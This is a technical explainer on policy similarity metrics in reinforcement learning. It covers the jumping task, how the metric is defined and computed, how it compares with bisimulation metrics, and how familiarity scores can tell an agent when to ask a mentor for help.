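# Policy similarity metrics: judging whether a situation is familiar by the actions it calls for

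## When do two situations call for the same behaviour, and why measure it?

A policy similarity metric measures the distance between situations by the actions they call for. Two situations are close when the best action is the same in both, now and in the steps that follow, whatever they look like. The metric comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues proposed it in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and explained it with a very small video game, the jumping task.

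The screen shows a floor with a white block at its left end and a grey obstacle further along. The agent moves the block with two actions, *right* and *jump*, where a jump carries the block forwards as well as up. The block clears the obstacle only if it jumps at one exact distance from it. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every time step and another 100 for reaching the right-hand edge, and the game ends if the block touches the obstacle. The agent receives only pixels, not coordinates. The obstacle can stand in 26 places and the floor can lie at 11 heights, which makes 286 versions of the game. Agarwal and colleagues trained their agent on 18 of them and tested it on the other 268.

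A person needs a few tries to see that all the versions are the same game, but standard learning methods do much worse. Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018), in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, designed the task with the colours the other way round (grey block, white obstacle), a reward of 1 for each pixel moved to the right, and 1,271 versions. Their agent mastered the six versions it practised on, then solved only 36 of the remaining 1,265. They attribute this to the practice versions having more than one solution. An agent can learn how far from the obstacle to jump, which works in every version. It can also memorise a jumping spot for each practice version, which it recognises by where the obstacle stands. This earns just as much reward in practice but doesn't help on new versions.

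In one version, the obstacle is near the middle of the screen and the floor is low. In another, the obstacle is further right and the floor is high. When the block is ten pixels short of the jumping point, hardly anything is in the same place on the two screens, but in both the agent should move *right* ten times, then *jump*, then move *right* until the edge. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning using Policy Similarity Embeddings* (Agarwal, 2021) gives another example, in which a character has to fetch a reward while keeping its distance from danger. The two opening scenes look different, but the best sequence of moves is the same. An agent that could measure this similarity could carry what it learned in one version over to the next.

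### The vocabulary

A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the screen. An *action* is a move available to the agent, and a *reward* is the number it receives after a move. An *environment* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for rewards and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. Each of the 286 versions is a separate environment. They share the same two actions but no states, because the obstacle and the floor are always visible and show which version it is.

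Rewards that come later count for less. A reward *n* steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ, the *discount factor*, is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, the bonus of 100 is worth about 60.5 when the block still has fifty steps to go. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the *optimal policy* earns the highest expected discounted reward. In the jumping task, the optimal policy chooses *jump* with probability 1 at the jumping point and *right* with probability 1 at every other point on the way.

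The policy similarity metric adds up, with discounting, how much the optimal actions from two states differ now and later. It is a *pseudometric*, which means that it is never negative, is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), but, unlike an ordinary distance, can be zero between two different things. This matters here because the two screens with the block ten pixels short of its jump are different states and should have distance zero.

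It uses two further distances. The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities over the same options is half the sum of their absolute differences. If one policy goes right with probability 0.9 and jumps with probability 0.1, while another has probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. For two policies that never randomise, it is 0 if they choose the same action and 1 if they choose different ones.

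The *Wasserstein distance* compares two probability distributions over next states, which is useful when an action can have several results. Given a distance between every pair of states, it is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. The jumping task has no randomness, so this example adds a slippery floor. In one version of the game, the action *right* moves the block with probability 0.7 and leaves it stuck with probability 0.3. In another version, both probabilities are 0.5. The distance is 0 between two states in which the block has moved, 0 between two states in which it is stuck, and 1 between a moved state and a stuck one. The best plan matches 0.5 of "moved" with "moved" and 0.3 of "stuck" with "stuck", which adds nothing to the total. The remaining 0.2 of "moved"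 has to go to "stuck", a distance of 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. Matching "moved" with "stuck" wherever possible would give a total of 0.8.

Total variation would be useless here. Two versions of the game have no states in common, so the total variation distance between their next states is always 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance can still be small because it accounts for how near the next states are to one another. In the real jumping task, each action has a single outcome, so the Wasserstein distance reduces to the distance between the two next states.

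An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a state, arranged so that distances between lists are meaningful. Agarwal and colleagues' network for the jumping task turns each screen into 64 numbers, and training pushes states with similar optimal behaviour towards similar lists.

### Knowing when to ask

The metric was invented to help agents carry skills over to new versions of a task. It has a second possible use when an agent can ask someone for help.

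An agent will meet states it never trained on, and in some of them it should let someone else decide. A *familiarity score* helps it choose when to do so. In its simplest form, the score is the distance from the new state to the nearest state in the training data, so a low score means the state is familiar. The agent acts alone when the score is below a threshold and asks for help otherwise. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) uses a scheme of this kind. Its agent stores states together with the actions it took in them. When it meets a new state, it finds the nearest stored state by straight-line distance and repeats the action stored with it. If no stored state lies within the threshold, the agent treats the new state as unknown.

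*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into an algorithm with guarantees for settings where some errors can't be undone. The agent can ask a *mentor*, who demonstrates the action he or she would take. At each step, the agent first decides what it would do on its own. It then searches its past requests for help for states where the mentor demonstrated that same action. If the nearest of these is within a threshold ε of the current state, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor, takes the demonstrated action, and stores the answer.

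The guarantee rests on an assumption called local generalization. If the agent in state *s* takes the action that the mentor would take in another state *s′*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between *s* and *s′*. The guarantee therefore depends on a sensible choice of distance.

The threshold ε sets the balance between harm and the number of questions asked. Plaut and colleagues prove a bound on expected damage that grows in proportion to ε, and a bound on the number of questions that includes a term that grows like 1/εⁿ, where *n* is the number of dimensions of the state. Halving the threshold halves the bound on damage but multiplies that term by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. This is a good reason to find a compact description of the state before measuring anything.

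Asking for help has a downside too. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark in which an agent decides at every step whether to act or to hand control to an expert. Each step under the expert reduces the agent's reward by a fixed share of the average reward per step, so at a share of 100%, an agent that always hands over control earns about nothing. They compared 23 methods for making this choice across 19 environments, and no single method was best in all of them. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) sets no penalty for asking, because the penalty varies too much between applications, and instead reports how well the agent does at each frequency of asking.

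### Why not compare the pixels?

Pixel distance, the most obvious way to compare two screens, fails to show whether they call for the same action, even in this tiny game. Tachet des Combes and colleagues describe a screen of 60 by 60 pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. The block is 5 pixels wide, 10 high and half as bright as white; the obstacle is 9 wide, 10 high and white; the floor is a white line one pixel thick. The distance between two screens is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 3,600 pixels.

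When the block is exactly at the jumping point, the right action is *jump*. Moving the block back by one pixel changes the right action to *right*, because a jump from there ends in a collision. Twenty pixels change by 0.5 each, so the distance between the two screens is √5, or about 2.2. If the floor, the block and the obstacle are instead all raised by one pixel from their original positions, the right action is still *jump*, but the distance is about 10.8 because the whole floor line has shifted to a new row. Only the first change affects the right action, yet it produces about a fifth of the distance.

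Storing more screens does not fix this. Suppose an agent has stored every screen from a perfect run of one version, then plays a version whose obstacle is one pixel further left. The jumping point also moves one pixel left. When the block reaches it, the corresponding stored screen, where the block jumped, is at a distance of 5. The stored screen with the block in the same position is closer, at about 4.5, but its stored action is *right*. An agent that copies its nearest neighbour therefore walks one pixel too far and crashes.

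Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, measured the same failure in a maze with a moving dot. They placed the dot in three positions, with the second at a true distance of 0.5 from the first and the third at 2.0. The pixel distances were almost the same, at 4.102 and 4.178. Whether a learned embedding did better depended on what the network was trained to do. A network trained only to compress and reconstruct the images put the third position closer to the first than the second position was. The order was correct (1.09 and 2.26) only when the network also had to predict how actions move the dot.

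Robotics has nonetheless largely moved to embeddings. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that reaches for a door handle and compares features of its current camera image with the nearest features from normal runs to detect problems such as someone blocking the view. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) measures novelty in the embedding that the robot's policy acts on, arguing that unusual embeddings predict failure better than unusual raw inputs.

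### Two demands on one number

A familiarity score has to stay low when situations differ only in ways that don't matter to the agent's task, and rise when they differ in ways that do. It is trivial to meet one of these requirements while ignoring the other. A score that is always zero meets the first, but the agent never asks for help. The second is met by a score that is zero only for exact repeats, but then the agent asks for help all the time because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, the exact same state never occurs twice in the real world.

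*Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot experiment that involves both demands. The robot has learned to put pens and markers into a mug and then meets a pencil. The pencil looks new, but the robot can handle it just as it handles a pen, so an alarm would waste the expert's time. A pen and a marker look fairly similar but have to go into the mug in different ways. A score that treated them as the same would let the robot proceed with the wrong motion.

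Scores in current use can react to harmless changes and miss ones that probably matter. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, attached several scores to a robot policy, each measuring how well the training demonstrations cover a new input. When they added mild noise to the camera images, the wrist-camera score rated a noisy image as less familiar than a clean one in 82% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%, though they observed no drop in the robot's success. In another test, they shifted the reported position of the robot's hand by 3 cm, which would probably spoil a grasp. One of the two scores meant to cover the whole input did no better than guessing, while a score that read only the robot's own position caught the shift every time.

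No one can list in advance which differences between situations are harmless. Colour is irrelevant in the original jumping task, but Agarwal and colleagues also made a version in which the block must jump over a red obstacle and run into a green one, so the right action depends on colour. In a medical example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray would normally carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a similarity score that treated size as one smooth dimension would still be high for the two cases, and a better description of the state would have to separate them.

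The X-ray case also shows that a difference between two situations can matter in more than one way. It may change the right action, or it may change only how bad a wrong action would be. A policy similarity metric responds to a change in the right action, at this step or a later one. If only the severity of a mistake changes, the distance stays at zero.

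## How is the distance between action sequences defined and computed?

The distance ignores the severity of a mistake because the formula for the policy similarity metric (PSM) contains no rewards. Rewards matter only indirectly, by settling which policy is optimal. Agarwal and colleagues define the distance between two states *x* and *y* as

d(x, y) = DIST(π(x), π(y)) + γ · W(P(x), P(y))

π(x) is the optimal policy's probability distribution over actions in state *x*, and DIST measures the distance between two such distributions. P(x) is the distribution over next states when the agent follows the optimal policy from *x*. W is the Wasserstein distance between two next-state distributions, and γ is the discount factor. DIST compares what the agent should do now, and the discounted Wasserstein term compares what it should do afterward.

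W weights each movement of probability between next states by the distance between those states. That distance is *d* itself, so the formula is recursive.

The two states may come from different environments, because Agarwal and colleagues pool the states of all environments into one set. Each state keeps the optimal policy and next-state probabilities of its own environment. The same formula can therefore compare a screen with a low floor to one with a high floor, or two screens from the same run.

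### Comparing the actions at one step

When there are only a few separate actions, DIST is the total variation distance, which in the jumping task is always 0 or 1.

Total variation is a poor measure of distance for continuous actions, such as the force of a robot's motor on a scale from −1 to 1, because it ignores how close two different actions are. If one policy always pushes with 0.50, its total variation distance from a policy that always pushes with 0.51 is 1, the same as from a policy that always pushes with −1. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use the difference between the two policies' mean actions, which is 0.01 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. With several motors, the differences are summed. Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, point out that most agents compute the mean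 action anyway, so this term does not have to be estimated.

Comparing only mean actions can hide a difference between policies. Suppose a car has a post straight ahead. One policy swerves left or right with equal probability, and another drives straight. Both have a mean steering angle of zero, so DIST is 0, but only the second hits the post. The problem is smaller in theory, because an optimal policy never has to randomise, but many of the policies that agents learn randomise on purpose to explore.

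The choice of DIST also sets the scale of the distance. Total variation is at most 1, so the whole distance is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. With mean actions, the upper bound depends on the units of the action. A familiarity threshold that works in one task may not work in another.

Ties between optimal actions can also distort the distance. If a robot can pass a pillar equally well on either side, one optimal policy may go left and another right. If the two policies act in identical rooms, the metric gives a distance of at least 1 between identical situations. The jumping task also has ties because, as Agarwal notes, the agent's actions after the jump don't affect the outcome. The distances are sensible only if the policy breaks ties the same way in every version of the task, for instance by always moving right.

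### Why there is exactly one answer

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the formula has exactly one solution, which is not guaranteed when *d* appears on both sides. They treat the formula as an update rule. They start with a guessed table of the distances between every pair of states, put it into the right-hand side, and get a new table.

If two guesses differ by at most δ for every pair of states, the Wasserstein distances computed from them also differ by at most δ. The best plan for moving probability under either guess moves a total probability of 1, so its total distance changes by at most δ when measured with the other guess. DIST doesn't depend on the guess, so after the update the two tables differ by at most γδ. Each further update shrinks this bound by the factor γ, so every starting guess converges to the same table. There can't be two different solutions, because the update would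 have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

If the first guess is zero everywhere, the table after *n* rounds includes only the differences in the next *n* actions. With total variation, the omitted differences add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the distance. When γ is 0.9, this bound is about 0.05 after 50 rounds and 0.0003 after 100.

The number of rounds is modest, but each round can take a lot of computation. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, estimate that computing one Wasserstein distance over *n* states takes about *n*³ operations in practice. A round needs one for every pair of states, so it takes about *n*⁵ operations, or 10¹⁵ for a thousand states. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, found a considerably faster method by rewriting the whole calculation as one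 linear program and solving a smoothed version. They worked on distances that compare rewards, but the recursion here has the same form.

### Two runs and a table

Most of this cost disappears when every action has a single outcome, because only the distance between the two next states remains, as Castro proved in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019). If the optimal policy leads from x₀ to x₁, x₂ and so on, and from y₀ to y₁, y₂ and so on, the formula becomes

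d(x₀, y₀) = DIST(π(x₀), π(y₀)) + γ · d(x₁, y₁)

The distance is the difference between the current actions, plus γ times the difference one step later, plus γ² times the difference two steps later, and so on. It is zero only if the two action sequences agree at every step.

Agarwal and colleagues compute the distance with dynamic programming, using a table built from one optimal run in each of two environments. The rows are the states of one run and the columns are the states of the other. Each entry starts as 0 if its two states call for the same action and 1 if they don't. The program then repeatedly recomputes each entry as its starting value plus γ times the entry diagonally below and to the right, which belongs to the two next states, until the numbers stop changing. If one run ends first, the program repeats its last state until the other ends.

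For example, suppose run A is *right, right, jump, right*, run B is *right, right, right, jump, right*, and γ = 0.9. The distance is easiest to compute backwards. At the fourth step, A moves right while B jumps, and nothing differs after that, so the distance is 1. At the third step, A jumps while B moves right, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. At the second step, both move right, so the distance is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. Both also move right at the first step, so the distance between the two opening states is 0.9 × 1.71 = 1.539.

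The table also shows that the distance between A's first state and B's second state is 0, because both are two steps before a jump. The program has matched corresponding moments in the two runs without being given the obstacles' positions. This table has 20 entries, and a table for two runs of fifty steps would have 2,500.

This computation requires both runs. There is no optimal run to put into the table for a version of the game that the agent has never played, so a neural network has to estimate from the screen alone which states are close.

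### No tolerance for timing

Suppose state *x* is three steps before its jump, so the optimal actions from it are *right* three times, then *jump*, then *right* until the edge. If the current action is step 0, the jump is at step 3. The table gives the distance from *x* to several states in another version of the task, with γ = 0.9.

| State in the other version | Steps at which the actions differ | Distance from *x* |
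|---|---|---|
| 3 steps before its jump | none | 0 |
| 4 steps before its jump | 3 and 4 | 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ = 1.385 |
| 5 steps before its jump | 3 and 5 | 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ = 1.319 |
| 10 steps before its jump | 3 and 10 | 0.9³ + 0.9¹⁰ = 1.078 |
| already past its jump | 3 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |

The metric rates the state four steps before its jump as the worst match in the table, though a person would probably call it the best match after the exact one. The metric compares actions step by step, so a jump that comes one step late counts as two differences, one at step 3 and one at step 4. When the second jump comes later still, its difference is discounted more, and the state counts as closer to *x*. A state in which the block has already cleared the obstacle is closer to *x* than any state whose jump is off by a few steps.

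This strictness suits the jumping task, but it suits tasks with some slack much less well. Suppose a robot can safely close its hand around a cup at either step 30 or step 31, and two runs differ only in which step it uses. At the start, the runs are 0.9³⁰ + 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.08 apart. At step 30, when the hand closes in one run and waits in the other, they are 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 apart. The difference is equally harmless at both moments, but a familiarity score built on this distance would climb steeply just as the robot reached the cup.

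The discount factor γ determines how much later differences in action add to the distance. With γ = 0.9, a single difference twenty steps ahead adds only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Even if the two states called for different actions at every step from the twentieth onwards, the distance would be at most 1.22, less than the penalty for jumping one step late in the table. An agent relying on this distance would get little warning that the actions called for will differ twenty steps later. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the contribution of the single difference to 0.82, but it also gives more weight to every difference in timing along the way.

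### When the optimal policy is unknown

So far we have assumed that the optimal policy in each training environment is known. In practice an agent usually has only a learned policy, which makes mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in the metric, and the bound shrinks as the learned policies approach the optimal ones.

In the worst case, such a guarantee requires the learned policy to be very accurate. Suppose its total variation distance from the optimal policy is at most *p* in every state. Each of the two policies in DIST can then be off by *p*, so DIST can be off by 2*p*. The next-state probabilities can also be off by *p* on each side, and any misplaced probability can be up to 1/(1 − γ) away from where it belongs. These errors add up to at most 2*p*/(1 − γ)² over all future steps. With γ = 0.9, the maximum error is 200*p* and the distance can't exceed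 10, so the guarantee rules nothing out once *p* reaches 5%.

The jumping task was far less sensitive to errors in the policy. Agarwal and colleagues replaced the optimal policy with ones that take the wrong action with probability ε. They varied ε from 0 to 0.5, where the policy chooses between the two actions at random. They computed the metric from these faulty policies and trained the embeddings on it, but the agent still learned by imitating the optimal actions, so the test isolates the effect of a bad metric. Generalization to unseen versions of the task stayed near-optimal up to ε = 0.4 and got worse only at ε = 0.5.

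Agarwal and colleagues think this is because the embeddings group states by the action that is most likely in the long run, which the faulty policies preserve. The arithmetic of total variation supports this explanation. At ε = 0.4, two states with the same best action have identical action probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, so DIST is still 0. For two states with different best actions, DIST falls from 1 to 0.2. If the program compares the same pairs of runs as before, every distance in the table shrinks to a fifth of its size, and each state keeps its nearest neighbours. At ε = 0.5, every distance is 0, so the metric can't distinguish between states.

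The errors in this test were equally common in every state, and there were only two actions. A learned policy is probably more likely to repeat the same mistake, for example by always jumping a step early when the floor is high. The metric would then put a high-floor state four steps before its correct jump at distance 0 from a low-floor state three steps before its own, and rescaling would not fix this. The test provides little evidence about this kind of error, and even less about agents that also have to learn their actions from the faulty policy.

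### When a state is at a distance from itself

A pseudometric must give every state a distance of 0 from itself. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists this condition for the reward-based metric. The PSM meets it even if the outcomes of actions are random. When a state is compared with itself, the two distributions over next states are identical, so the optimal transport plan moves nothing.

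Estimating the Wasserstein distance from data requires finding the optimal transport plan, which is very hard when states are long lists of continuous numbers. One shortcut is to draw one next state for *x*, independently draw one for *y*, and use the distance between the two. Bertran and colleagues attribute this shortcut to the PSM in continuous control tasks and show that it puts a state at a positive distance from itself.

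Estimating the distance between two states by drawing their next states independently can make a state look closer to a different state than to itself. Suppose *x* is a state on the slippery floor where the block moves with probability 0.7, and moved and stuck states are again at distance 1. When *x* is compared with itself, one block moves and the other sticks in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of draws, so the next states are 0.42 apart on average. When *x* is compared with a state whose floor is less slippery, where the block moves with probability 0.9, the outcomes differ in only 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34% of draws, for an average of 0.34.

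Bertran and colleagues regard this as the most serious consequence, since the order of the distances no longer reflects differences in behaviour. It would be a serious fault in a familiarity score, because an agent could return to the exact state it trained on and still score above zero. The score would also be highest where outcomes are most random, however often the agent had been there.

The objection applies to the estimate, not to the Wasserstein definition. It also doesn't apply to the original jumping task, where every draw gives the same next state, and Castro and colleagues say that the method of Agarwal and colleagues assumes deterministic environments. But the objection can still apply in a deterministic environment if the policy randomises, because two independent draws from the same state can produce different actions that lead to different states. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025)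 state the same requirement in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* for the distance in *MICo*, which also pairs next states independently. They say that, in general, equivalent states are at distance 0 only if both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

Bertran and colleagues' remedy is to use the same noise for both states. A simulator of the slippery floor draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and, in state *x*, moves the block if *u* is below 0.7. When *x* is compared with itself using the same *u*, the outcomes always match, so the distance is 0. The state with probability 0.9 has a different outcome from *x* only when *u* falls between 0.7 and 0.9, so the distance is 0.2, which equals the Wasserstein distance.

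Bertran and colleagues prove that the shared-noise distance is never smaller than the one with the Wasserstein term. The two are equal if the components of the next state vary independently of one another and the distance is a suitable sum over components, but otherwise the shared-noise distance can be too large. Suppose another version of the game has a fifty-fifty floor, and its program uses the random number the other way round, so that the block sticks when *u* is *below* 0.5. The outcomes now differ whenever *u* is below 0.5 or above 0.7, so the estimate is 0.8, while the Wasserstein distance is 0.2. To avoid this error, a given random number has to favour the same outcome in both environments.

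Bertran and colleagues get around this by training a single network to predict the embedding of the next state for every state. The network outputs an average and a spread, and the predicted next state is the average plus the spread multiplied by a noise vector. For each pair of states, the program uses one noise vector to pick both actions and another to pick both next states. It then trains the distance to match the difference in actions plus the discounted distance between the predicted next states. Any errors in the network's predictions end up in the distances. In their control tasks, the correction changed the scores of the action-based distance only a little.

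Other researchers avoid finding the optimal transport plan in different ways. Of the five reward-based methods that Luo and colleagues compared, three assume that next states follow a bell curve, for which a close relative of the Wasserstein distance has an exact formula. The other two pair next states that are sampled independently. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) also uses independent pairing, for agents built on language models, on the grounds that training on such pairs still converges to a distance that reflects similar behaviour.

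Castro and colleagues defend independent pairing because it lets a program learn the distance from ordinary recorded moves, with a proof that the learned distance converges to the right values. They call the result a *diffuse metric*, meaning that the distance between a state and itself need not be zero, and they interpret this self-distance as a measure of how widely the state's outcomes scatter. To make it behave more like a normal distance, they subtract half of each state's self-distance from the distance between the two states. On the slippery floor, *x* has a self-distance of 0.42 and the state with probability 0.9 has one of 0.18, so the corrected distance between them is 0.34 − 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.04. The corrected distance from *x* to itself is 0, so *x* is now closer to itself than to the other state.

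Before the subtraction, the distance between two states is always at least as large as the difference in the reward the agent can expect from them. The corrected distance can be smaller than that difference, as in an example from Castro and colleagues where the distance is about 1.29 and the difference is 1.8. In randomly generated environments the corrected distance still exceeded the difference on average, but it can't support a safety argument that needs the inequality to hold for every pair of states.

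## How does it differ from comparing rewards?

Agarwal and colleagues adapted the policy similarity metric from the older *bisimulation metric*, which adds the difference between two states' rewards to the difference between the states they lead to. They kept its recursive form and discounting but compared actions instead of rewards. Two states can therefore be close under one metric and far apart under the other.

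### The older distance

Bisimulation began in theoretical computer science as a test of whether two processes behave identically. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) worked out a version for environments with actions and rewards. Two states are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves equivalent. An agent can treat equivalent states as one and solve a smaller problem. But the test is all or nothing: a reward of 1.00 in one state and 1.01 in the other is enough to fail it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004) therefore turned it into a distance:

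d(x, y) = maxₐ [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W(P(x, a), P(y, a)) ]

R(x, a) is the expected reward for action *a* in state *x*, and P(x, a) is the distribution over next states. For each action, the formula adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted Wasserstein distance between the next states, then keeps the largest total. A single action can therefore separate two states, even if no sensible agent would take it. Suppose two stretches of road are identical except that steering off the edge gives a reward of -1 on one and -50 on the other. Their bisimulation distance is at least 49, but their policy similarity distance is 0 because the best action on both is to stay on the road.

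Castro's on-policy version, from the same work that simplified the deterministic case, drops the maximum and follows one fixed policy π:

d(x, y) = |R^π(x) − R^π(y)| + γ · W(P^π(x), P^π(y))

Here R^π and P^π are the rewards and next states that π produces. This version is much easier to estimate. It becomes the policy similarity metric if π is the optimal policy and DIST replaces the difference in rewards.

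### Same actions, different rewards

Agarwal and colleagues compare two short corridors. The first has a start x₀, a middle x₁ and an end x₂, and the second has y₀, y₁ and y₂. In both, the right behaviour is action a₀ at the start and a₁ in the middle. A correct action pays 1 in the first corridor and 3 in the second. A wrong action pays nothing and ends the run. Any person would match x₀ with y₀. With γ = 0.9, the distances from x₀ are:

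| State in the second corridor | Bisimulation | On-policy bisimulation | Policy similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₀, the true counterpart | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0 |
| y₁, which calls for the other action | 3.0 | 2.9 | at least 1 |

The rewards at x₀ and y₀ differ by 2 now and by 2 again one step later, so the distance is 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. For x₀ and y₁, the action that differs most is a₁. It gives a reward of 3 in y₁ and 0 in x₀ and ends both runs, so the distance is 3.0. Under the optimal policy, x₀ gives a reward of 1 and y₁ gives 3. One step later, x₁ gives another 1 and the second corridor has finished, so the distance is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9.

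Both reward-based distances place x₀ closer to y₁ than to y₀, but an agent in x₀ that copied the action from y₁ would earn nothing instead of 1.9. This happens whenever the rewards in the second corridor are more than 1 + 1/γ times those in the first, or about 2.1 times here. x₀ is also only 1.9 away from y₂, where the run is already over, which makes it closer to y₂ than to y₀.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that there are pairs of environments in which every pair of states at policy similarity distance 0 has a bisimulation distance arbitrarily close to the maximum, which is the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ. Rescaling the rewards would fix this mismatch in the corridors but not in the jumping task, where every version already uses the same reward scale.

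### Same rewards, different actions

A perfect run of the jumping task earns a reward of 1 per step and 100 at the right-hand edge, wherever the obstacle is. Two screens from the same step of two perfect runs are therefore followed by the same rewards, and their on-policy bisimulation distance is 0.

Agarwal and colleagues compare two versions of the task, one with the obstacle at position 25 and one with it at position 45. When the block reaches the jumping point in the first version, the screen that comparing rewards puts at distance 0 in the second version shows the block in the same place, with the obstacle 20 positions further away. The correct action on that screen is to move right, but an agent that did the same in the first version would crash.

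The true counterpart is the screen where the block is at the jumping point of the second version. There the block is 20 steps nearer the bonus, so the rewards don't line up. If the block has 50 steps to go in the first version and 30 in the second, and γ = 0.99, the on-policy distance between the two jumping points is about 148. Most of this comes from the two bonuses of 100, which arrive at different times and so count as two differences. The policy similarity distance between the same two points is 0.

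Worst-case bisimulation doesn't make the false match, because its distances also depend on what happens if the block moves right at the jumping point. The block crashes in one version of the task but not in the other, so the two screens are far apart. But the metric also puts the two true counterparts at least 148 apart, so it doesn't match them either.

### What each distance guarantees

The bisimulation metric bounds the difference in optimal value, which is the expected discounted reward under the best policy:

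|V\*(x) − V\*(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The on-policy bisimulation distance likewise bounds the difference between two states' values under the policy it follows. In the corridors, the bound is exact for the two starting states, whose values of 1.9 and 5.7 differ by 3.8. The bound is very loose in the jumping task, where the two jumping points are 148 apart but have values of about 100.6 and 100.7. Their values are so close because the steady reward for surviving longer almost exactly offsets the delay of the bonus. A small bisimulation distance therefore guarantees similar values, but states that are far apart can have similar values too.

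The policy similarity metric guarantees something about actions. Suppose an agent has an optimal policy for environment X and finds itself in environment Y. In each state *y*, it looks up the nearest state x̃ in X and acts as the optimal policy would there. At every step, take the total variation distance between this copied behaviour and the optimal behaviour in Y, discount it, and add everything up. For policies that never randomise, the sum is a discounted count of wrong actions. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

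expected discounted disagreement ≤ (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · d(x̃, y)

With γ = 0.9, the factor is 19. If the distance is 0, the copied policy is optimal.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. For one step, the disagreement is DIST, which is part of *d*. For a longer run, the proof first treats the case where the agent follows the optimal policy now and copies afterwards, then adds a correction for acting wrongly now.

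By the induction assumption, the later disagreement from each next state is at most the factor times the distance to its nearest known state in X. The Wasserstein plan pairs the next state with some state in X, which is at least as far away as the nearest one. So the average later disagreement is at most the factor times the Wasserstein distance.

The correction accounts for the chance that a wrong action leads somewhere the optimal policy wouldn't go. If the two policies differ by TV, the bound includes 2·TV for misplaced probability, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total future disagreement. Discounting this by γ and adding the current disagreement gives TV · (1 + 2γ/(1 − γ)), which equals TV · (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). Both parts now have the same factor, so their sum is that factor times *d*.

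The bound is informative only when the distance is small. The total disagreement can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the theorem adds nothing once the distance reaches 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.53 when γ = 0.9. With this γ, a single differing action must be at least seven steps away to keep the distance below that threshold. The distance must be below 1/19 to guarantee less disagreement than one immediate wrong action, which puts the first difference at least 28 steps away.

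The bound is looser than it needs to be because the proof counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. Since only the extra probability can add disagreement, the missing part can be dropped, which lowers the factor from 19 to 10. The bound then remains informative up to a distance of 1.

No such theorem can hold for on-policy bisimulation. In the jumping task, it assigns a distance of 0 to two screens that call for different actions, so any bound proportional to that distance would be 0 even though the resulting error is not.

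An agent can't copy in this way in a new environment, because computing the distance requires the optimal policy there too. Agarwal and colleagues instead use the theorem to justify learning a mapping that generalizes to new states. The theorem also doesn't account for how bad each wrong action is, so bounding the lost value requires a further assumption about how much value a mistake can lose.

### Which states can an agent merge?

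Both distances give a graded answer to the older question of which states an agent can treat as one without harm. Li, Walsh and Littman ranked five rules for deciding this in 2006, and Abel reviews them in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Each rule in the table permits every merge that the rule above it permits, and possibly more.

| What merged states must share | Does solving the merged problem always give an optimal policy? |
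|---|---|
| Rewards and next merged states, for every action (exact bisimulation) | Yes |
| The value of every action, under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The optimal action and its value | Yes |
| The optimal action only | No |

The last answer is surprising because the same action is optimal in all the merged states. The agent can therefore still represent the optimal policy, but finding it is difficult.

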